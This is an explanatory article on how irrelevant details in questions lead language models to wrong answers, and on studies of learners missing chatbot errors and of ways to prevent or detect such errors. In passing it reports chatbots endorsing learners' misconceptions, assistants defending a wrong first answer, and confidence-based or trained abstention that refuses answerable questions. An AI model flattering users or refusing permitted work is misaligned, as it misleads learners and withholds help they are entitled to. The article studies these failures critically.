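In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners notice errors by programming a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to make specific factual mistakes. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They could check the chatbot against an online textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems through a button under every reply. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

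Practice scores dropped more for participants who knew less about statistics. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does little to protect someone who knows almost nothing about the topic. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were also less likely to report errors.

The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the errors they saw. Participants could also use the chatbot during practice, so some of the drop must come from copying its wrong answers. But Li and colleagues found that undetected errors also damaged learning and participants' belief in their own ability.

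In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve math problems. One group got accurate feedback from a language model, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that was always wrong, and one got none. Only the groups with always-accurate and always-wrong feedback improved significantly between the first test and the last. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how the feedback affected learning.

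Students soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time, so this result gives little reassurance about an assistant that is wrong once in fifty replies. The group with half-wrong feedback is a closer match, and it showed no significant improvement. However, each group had only about 63 people, and the first and last tests used identical questions.

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, also found that people who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, though less than people who saw correct explanations. A solution that uses an irrelevant number may do more harm, because it demonstrates a wrong method, while an explanation with an arithmetic error still demonstrates the right one. Wrong methods can also be more common than arithmetic errors. In an experiment with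 high school students in Turkey, described by the public broadcaster KQED, ChatGPT's arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its approach 42% of the time. The students often just asked it for the answer.

Telling students to look for errors helps only some of them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students examined a solution by OpenAI's o1 that contained three mistakes. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem first, reached the same wrong answer as o1, and didn't know how to continue. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mention invented citations and facts most often, but this probably reflects which errors they can detect. They would rarely report a surplus number in a calculation.

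In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) then tried two changes to the tutor. When it expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors. They may also help when a question contains irrelevant numbers, because the mistake is in the reasoning and there is less text to check.

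The errors planted in these experiments were not caused by irrelevant details, and they were far more frequent than a good tutor's errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for education, and found factual errors in five. *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023) reports that researchers rejected 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints, all for wrong answers or wrong steps. The tasks are too different for these figures to measure progress, but tutoring models have clearly improved. The planted errors show how much harm an error does when it occurs, and a student alone with a chatbot has no human tutor to remove it.

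### Three replies to one problem

*GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026), another set of altered school problems in Bangla, includes a problem with an irrelevant number of the kind a teacher might add. Rubel chews 4 pieces of gum a day. A pack contains 15 pieces, of which 1/5 are strawberry flavored. How many packs does he need for 30 days? He needs 4 × 30 = 120 pieces, and 120/15 = 8 packs. The table gives three invented replies.

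| Reply | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Fluent wrong solution | "Rubel needs 4 × 30 = 120 pieces. In each pack, 15 ÷ 5 = 3 pieces are strawberry, which leaves 15 − 3 = 12. Since 120 ÷ 12 = 10, he needs 10 packs." |
| Correct solution that ignores the number | "Rubel needs 4 × 30 = 120 pieces. Each pack has 15. Since 120 ÷ 15 = 8, he needs 8 packs." |
| Correct solution that explains the number | "Rubel needs 4 × 30 = 120 pieces. Each pack has 15, and the strawberry ones count because he can chew any flavor. Since 120 ÷ 15 = 8, he needs 8 packs. You don't need the 1/5." |

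The wrong solution uses every number and gives a whole number of packs, which students often take as a sign that they are right. Because the mistake is a common one, a teacher marking it would probably assume that the student had made it. The student might also learn to use every number in a problem. That habit gives correct answers on most exercises, so it could last until a test includes an irrelevant number. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) similarly distinguishes errors that students soon notice, which mainly waste time, from convincing wrong explanations that "silently" introduce incorrect ideas.

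The second reply is enough for a student who only wants to check an answer of 8. A student who got 10 would learn that 10 is wrong but would have to work out why. The third reply gives the reason, so it probably teaches that student the most, though none of these experiments compared replies of this kind.

The third reply may give away too much to a student who hasn't tried the problem yet. Mentioning the 1/5 does no harm if the teacher set the problem to practice multiplication and division. But if the teacher added the 1/5 to test whether students can pick out the relevant facts, "You don't need the 1/5" answers the main question and leaves only routine arithmetic. The second reply also gives this away, though less openly, because the student can copy a solution that already leaves out the number. An assistant usually can't tell from the problem alone what the teacher wanted to test, but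 the teacher could mention it in the instructions, or the assistant could ask.

A tutor could instead ask a question that doesn't single out the surplus number, such as "What does each number tell you?" Some evidence supports this approach. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), Socratic tutoring, which guides learners with questions, improved their performance on new problems similar to those they had practiced. It also reduced their frustration and increased their interest and their own estimates of how much they had learned. Among the 99 learners in the Socratic group, those who corrected more of their errors did better afterwards, although more able learners may be better at both.

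Other studies also support letting students try first. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people had attempted the problem before reading them. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints to help someone correct a wrong solution. About 45% of the hints from students without AI missed every mistake in the solution, compared with 25% of those from students who had AI help from the start and 12.5% of those from students who wrote their own hint before seeing the AI's. The last group was also the best at leaving out irrelevant information.

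Once a student has tried the problem and answered 10 packs, the assistant can explain why the strawberry pieces count without spoiling the exercise. But it has to recognize the mistake. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) describes children who got spoken help from Gemini with Scratch, a programming language made of blocks. The child's work contained a mistake in 555 of the classroom exchanges, and Gemini missed it in 371, about two thirds. An assistant may also agree with a mistaken student. Bo (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 novices work on a problem with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions, and 71% did not notice. A student who explains that they left out the strawberry pieces and is told that this was good thinking will be more certain of 10 than before.

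## Ways to prevent the error or bring it to light

A developer can try to get the model to answer 50 to the notebook problem, or make sure that a user who gets 42 also gets a reason to doubt it. Some methods do only one of these. An assistant that solves each problem five times and shows only the most common answer will be right more often than one that makes a single attempt. But when the wrong answer wins three to two, the user sees an ordinary reply and doesn't learn that the attempts disagreed. If the assistant also showed the split, the answer would still be wrong, but the user would have a reason to doubt it.

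### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

In their 2023 test, Shi and colleagues added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt. With this instruction, code-davinci-002 solved 77.8% of the problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, up from 72.4%. It had solved 95.0% of the original problems, which had no irrelevant sentence, so the instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss. Telling the model only that it was solving grade-school math problems made no significant difference, so the improvement came from the words about irrelevant information.

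Showing the model a solved example with an irrelevant fact (four peaches in a problem about apples) helped about as much as the instruction, with 76.8% accuracy. Combining the two gave 78.1%, hardly better than the instruction alone. None of these methods lowered accuracy much on ordinary problems, where the instruction reduced it from 60.3% to 58.8%.

These results come from a model in the GPT-3 family. Irrelevant details barely reduce the accuracy of the best 2026 models in arithmetic and logic, so an instruction to ignore them can't help much there. It might help more with weaker models or messier documents, but it doesn't specify which facts to ignore.

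### Identifying the irrelevant facts first

Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, tried to fill that gap. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the problem into conditions, each with at most one number.
2. Use a small language model to measure how similar in meaning each condition is to the question and to the other conditions. Any condition that scores below 0.5 on either measure is a suspect.
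3. Ask the main model whether each suspect is relevant to solving the problem.
4. Give the main model the whole problem again, along with its own verdicts and an instruction to ignore the irrelevant conditions.

They also tried deleting the conditions the model had judged irrelevant. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on two sets of 1,000 problems from GSM-IC.

| Method | Two-step problems | Longer problems |
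|---|---|---|
| No help | 87.0% | 82.0% |
| General instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Delete the conditions judged irrelevant | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Keep them, but tell the model which to ignore | 92.7% | 88.6% |

Deleting the conditions that the model labeled irrelevant worked no better than the general instruction, even though it took several extra steps. Wu and colleagues explain that the model sometimes labeled a useful condition irrelevant. A model that has only been told to ignore such a condition can still use it, which is impossible once the condition is deleted.

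### How a filter removes a fact that matters

One of their examples shows how easily a filter can delete a fact the question needs. Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question asks for Steve's height in inches. The correct answer is 66 + 6 = 72. The similarity measure marked both Mary's height and Steve's growth as possibly irrelevant. Deleting both would leave a problem that still makes sense but has the answer 66. The third step is meant to keep facts like Steve's growth, but it relies on the same model that has trouble with irrelevant facts.

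Language models also make the opposite mistake, adding relevant facts when asked for irrelevant ones. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 add irrelevant conditions to existing problems. In one, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much, so she still needs $5. GPT-3.5 added that her grandparents later gave her $2 for good grades, which lowers the amount to $3. A second check by a language model caught the mistake. A filter that removed the new sentence as a remark about school would wrongly change the answer back to $5.

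A filter could remove every irrelevant sentence and still do more harm than good, because even a small rate of deleting relevant facts adds up over a long document. Suppose the filter has a 2% chance of deleting each relevant fact, independently of the others. If an answer depends on three facts, the filter will remove at least one of them 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup> ≈ 6% of the time. If it depends on ten, as a legal answer might, the figure is about 18%.

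Lee and colleagues studied three automatic methods that rewrite prompts or organize the material a model works from. The methods removed only part of the irrelevant material, sometimes discarded information the task needed, and hardly improved accuracy.

Filtering can also make an error harder to see. If the filter removes a relevant fact, the model never receives it, so neither its working nor its answer will mention it. The system could avoid this by listing what it removed, so that someone who knows Steve could object.

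### Training on problems with distractors

A developer can train the model to ignore irrelevant details instead of removing them from the question. In the GSM-DC experiments, training on heavily distracting problems raised a small Llama model's score on problems with irrelevant details from 35.9% to 78.0%, without lowering its score on problems that had none.

Training on problems with only a few irrelevant quantities was much less successful. A copy that Yang and colleagues trained this way scored 64.8% on problems with distractors and 67.3% on clean ones, compared with 82.0% on clean ones for the copy trained without distractors. Adding a few easy distractors to the training data could therefore make a model worse at ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues don't explain why, and larger models may not show the same pattern.

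None of the copies did well on problems with more steps than they had seen in training, so the team added a second model that scores unfinished solutions. They trained it on solutions with planted mistakes, some involving irrelevant quantities and some involving arithmetic. The first model generates several possible next steps, the second scores them, and the search continues from the most promising. This raised the best copy's score on the longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%, but on problems of familiar length only from 78.0% to 79.5%. It still failed on about three quarters of the longer problems, and the method doesn't identify the wrong solutions for the user.

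### Rewarding the model for finding useful information

Training by reward usually scores only the final answer. Lee and colleagues point out that this can reward a model that was distracted but still answered correctly, or one that answered from memory without using the material it was given. They added a second reward, called RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward). As it reasons, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked passage, and a separate judge model gives a reward if the passage matches the information known to be helpful.

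The training questions came with combinations of a helpful hint and irrelevant material. The table compares RARE with the alternatives on NoisyBench when the questions include hard negatives (texts written to resemble the question). The scores are harmonic means over 11 datasets.

| Model | Untreated | Prompting | Fine-tuning on examples | Reward for the answer | Answer reward plus RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
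| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

Prompting barely helped the two Qwen models, and fine-tuning on example answers made them much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages abilities the model already had. Adding RARE to the ordinary answer reward raised scores by about two points for all three models. The answer reward produced most of the improvement for Qwen3-4B but almost none for Qwen3-30B, where most of the small gain came from RARE.

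The DeepSeek model's harmonic mean quadrupled, mainly because its lowest score, on a customer service dataset, rose from 0.8 to 7.2. The ordinary mean of the 11 scores rose 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. Qwen3-4B's largest reported gain, with random documents, is also doubtful. The paper gives the final score as 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6.

All of these comparisons use questions with added material, so part of the gain may come from the models getting better in general. Lee and colleagues report that the share of reasoning that followed irrelevant material fell during training with RARE, which suggests the models also learned to ignore it. However, the method requires training questions for which somebody has already identified the useful information. A developer can arrange this with generated hints, but it would be expensive for bankruptcy files.

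RARE could also help with detection, though its developers didn't test it for this. The marked passage shows what the model considered useful. If an assistant showed this passage to the user, the user could spot the error by seeing that the passage included the blue notebooks.

### Asking the same question several times

No method prevents every error, so users and developers also need ways to find the ones that remain. The simplest is to ask the assistant the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and treat any disagreement between the answers as a sign of a possible error.

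Asking the same question several times works as a check when the model is undecided. If the model gives the wrong answer, 42, with probability *p* on each attempt, then *k* attempts will all give 42 with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. With *p* at 60%, five attempts will all agree on 42 only 8% of the time, so the user will nearly always see conflicting answers. With *p* at 99%, they will all agree 95% of the time, and the user will probably become more confident in the wrong answer.

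When Shi and colleagues took 20 solutions to each GSM-IC problem and used the most common answer, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the problems, so comparing them would have exposed most of the model's mistakes.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) studied errors in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 16 attempts. It used science and trivia questions without irrelevant details. A check based on how much the answers varied had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers differed between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing, when they didn't. The low scores are almost inevitable, because right answers can't vary less than wrong answers that never vary.

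One study found that larger models from the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than small models did, but repeated the same error about as often or slightly more often. Asking a question several times and comparing the answers would therefore miss a growing share of the errors as models improve.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how far agreement among repeated answers can be trusted on hard questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people put graduate-level science questions and competition math problems to three OpenAI models, 50 times each. In 77% of cases on the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Although the participants wrote their own prompts, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 got a consistent but wrong answer on 28% of the science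 questions. Reordering the answer options showed that part of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions, so anyone who repeats a multiple-choice question should shuffle the options.

### Why different models share an error

Asking a second model should help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently. At least two of them will be wrong on only 2.8% of questions. If they all fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers, a majority vote will still be wrong 10% of the time.

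Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one set of tests, two models choosing wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but two related Meta models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same company, or with a similar design or size, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Similar training data could explain this. If nearly every exercise in that data requires all the numbers it gives, models from several companies could all learn to subtract the blue notebooks.

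In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors are one reason the vote did worse, and weaker models outvoting the best one may be another. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random would also often include a correct guess.

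Tan and colleagues give a much lower figure. Of the questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error, a larger Llama model also repeated that error on only 9.6%. The figures measure different things. The 87% covers only questions that the compared models got wrong, and they chose from a short list of options. The 9.6% includes questions that the second model answered correctly, and the models wrote their own answers, so they could be wrong in many more ways. A second model can therefore catch many errors that asking the same model again would miss, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

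Tan and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal activity of both models. When the second model was larger and from a different family, this raised the AUC for detecting one Qwen model's repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.88. The method requires access to the internal activity of at least one model, which ordinary users don't have.

### Removing the suspect sentence

To test whether a particular detail affected an answer, a user can run a small version of the experiment that researchers use:

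1. Find the sentence that may be irrelevant.
2. Delete it and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Ask the question again in a new conversation, where the assistant can't refer to its first answer.
4. Compare the two answers.

For the notebook problem, the assistant might answer 42 with the sentence about blue covers and 50 without it. The user can then decide whether the color of a cover should change a count. In Betty's case, removing the sentence also changes the answer, from 3 to 5, but 3 was right because the $2 matters. A changed answer therefore shows only that someone needs to check whether the sentence is relevant. Automatically choosing the answer without the sentence would be a form of filtering, with the same risk of losing a detail that matters.

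If the answer stays the same after the irrelevant sentence is removed, that sentence probably didn't cause an error, but the answer could still be wrong for another reason. For example, a model that counts 12 years between the ages of 23 and 34, instead of 11, will probably do so whether or not the question includes a sentence about a tree.

Some answers will also change by chance. If an assistant gets 95% of its attempts at a question right, two attempts at identical wording will differ nearly 10% of the time if its mistakes vary. Asking each version three times makes it easier to tell the sentence's effect from chance. For a long document, testing every sentence separately would take hundreds of requests and would still miss an error caused by two sentences together. No published study seems to have measured how many wrong answers this check catches or how many false alarms it raises.

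### Solvers and calculators

A calculator can check the arithmetic but not whether the assistant used the right facts. In the GSM-DC test of the model trained without distractors, a perfect calculator would have fixed only about one in twelve failures.

Letting the model write a program has the same weakness. When Shi and colleagues had code-davinci-002 answer with short Python programs and ran them, it solved 83.0% of the original problems but only 54.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence, a bigger drop than with written steps. On the problem about Maria's soap, the program multiplied 2 by 12 to get 24 bars a year instead of six, so the computer returned $192, the correct cost of 24 bars.

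An independent solver has to set up the problem itself:

1. A person or another program turns the original question into equations or rules, without seeing the assistant's working.
2. The solver calculates the answer.
3. Someone compares it with the assistant's answer and looks for the first difference between the two solutions.

An irrelevant detail can get in at the first step, when the facts are entered, so that step determines how much protection the check gives. A program that already contains the rules of bankruptcy law can apply them reliably, but somebody still has to enter who owns the savings account. If the same assistant enters the facts, the check isn't independent.

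### Listing the facts used and left out

The fourth check asks the assistant to account for its choice of facts:

1. Ask for a list of every fact in the question.
2. Have the assistant mark each one as used or left out, with a short reason.
3. Compare the list with the original question, in case a fact is missing from it.
4. Recalculate the answer from the facts marked as used.

For a wrong answer to the notebook problem, the list might include "8 blue covers: used, subtracted from the total". That entry is easier to notice than a subtraction in the middle of a solution. The check can also catch the opposite mistake, omitting a relevant detail, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro left the restart out of the download problem.

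The fourth step is necessary because a model can write a sensible list that doesn't match its calculation. It might mark the blue covers as left out and still answer 42. A reader who saw only the list would be reassured, just as readers often accept wrong answers that come with full explanations.

In the closest test, Wu and colleagues asked about the irrelevant conditions before GPT-3.5 solved the problem, and naming them raised its accuracy by about six points. This is evidence that naming the conditions first can help prevent errors, but it doesn't show how often a list requested after the answer would reveal one.

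### Why most alarms can be false

Like an assistant's own warnings, these checks can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Imagine an assistant that answers 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. It raises 0.8 × 30 = 24 true alarms and 0.05 × 970 = 48.5 false ones on average. The share of alarms that are real is

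24 / (24 + 48.5) ≈ 33%

or about one in three. The user has to look at 72 or 73 answers instead of 1,000, and among those the check didn't flag, the error rate falls from 3% to about 0.65%. For half the alarms to be real, the check could flag no more than 24 of the 970 right answers, or 2.5%.

Combining two checks can reduce either missed errors or false alarms. The table assumes the two checks are equally good and make independent mistakes.

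| Rule for raising an alarm | Wrong answers caught, of 30 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 24 | 48.5 | 33% |
| Either of two checks | 28.8 | 94.6 | 23% |
| Both checks | 19.2 | 2.4 | 89% |

Reviewing an answer only when both checks flag it suits a busy office where people would start to ignore more frequent alarms. For a court filing, it is better to review the answer when either check flags it. The benefit of combining checks depends on their errors being independent. If both checks consist of asking the same model again, they will probably miss the same errors, and the second check adds little.

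### Answering only when confident

A developer can design the assistant to decline to answer whenever its confidence is too low, which researchers call selective answering. This turns some silent wrong answers into visible failures, but the assistant also refuses some questions it would have answered correctly.

We can calculate the size of this drawback from Ding's figures. The table gives approximate results per 100 science questions for a model that answers only when at least 80% of its 50 attempts at a question agree, and otherwise declines.

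| Model | Right and wrong if it always answers | Right and wrong with the rule | Declined | Declined but would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 and 48 | 40 and 22 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58 and 42 | 42 and 17 | 41 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 and 52 | 40 and 37 | 23 | 8 |

The rule removed more than half of the smaller model's wrong answers but caused 12 to 16 needless refusals per 100 questions. It worked much less well for GPT-4.1, which repeated its errors more often. These results come from 2025 models tested on very hard questions, so the balance between errors removed and needless refusals would be different for an assistant that is right 97% of the time.

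In the test by Kalai and colleagues, the four models gave between 3 and 13 fewer right answers per 100 factual questions when they abstained every time two answers differed.

Other researchers train the model itself to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learns to decline unanswerable questions and then say what is missing or ask for it. A user who learns that the dog's weight is missing, for example, can supply it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) presents a method for training separate policies for different levels of risk, so that a developer could choose a more cautious one for medicine than for a quiz.

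Training of this kind could make a model refuse answerable questions that contain irrelevant details. The notebook problem has an answer, but a model that has learned to refuse anything unusual might decline it because of the blue covers. To prevent this, developers could include answerable questions with irrelevant details in the training and reward the model for solving them. They would also have to report needless refusals on such questions separately, since a single abstention score would mix them with justified ones.

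### What a user can do without special tools

The user often knows better than any filter which facts matter. Someone who is certain that a detail doesn't affect the answer should leave it out. Someone who isn't certain should keep it and say why it's there, for example "eight have blue covers, but I'm counting all of them". If the assistant has a reasoning mode, it's worth turning on for questions with many facts, because it removed most of the loss of accuracy in the logic tests.

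When an answer matters, the user can ask the assistant to list the facts it used and left out, then compare the list with the original question. If a sentence in the question looks suspicious, they can delete it and ask again in a new conversation. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is a poor substitute, since the assistant may defend its first answer.

Users can also check many answers against the story in the question in a few seconds, without sending a second request. An answer of 10 packs of gum would give Rubel 150 pieces, but he chews only 120 in 30 days. An answer of 42 notebooks left after the teachers hand out 40 would mean the school started with 82, but six boxes of 15 hold 90.
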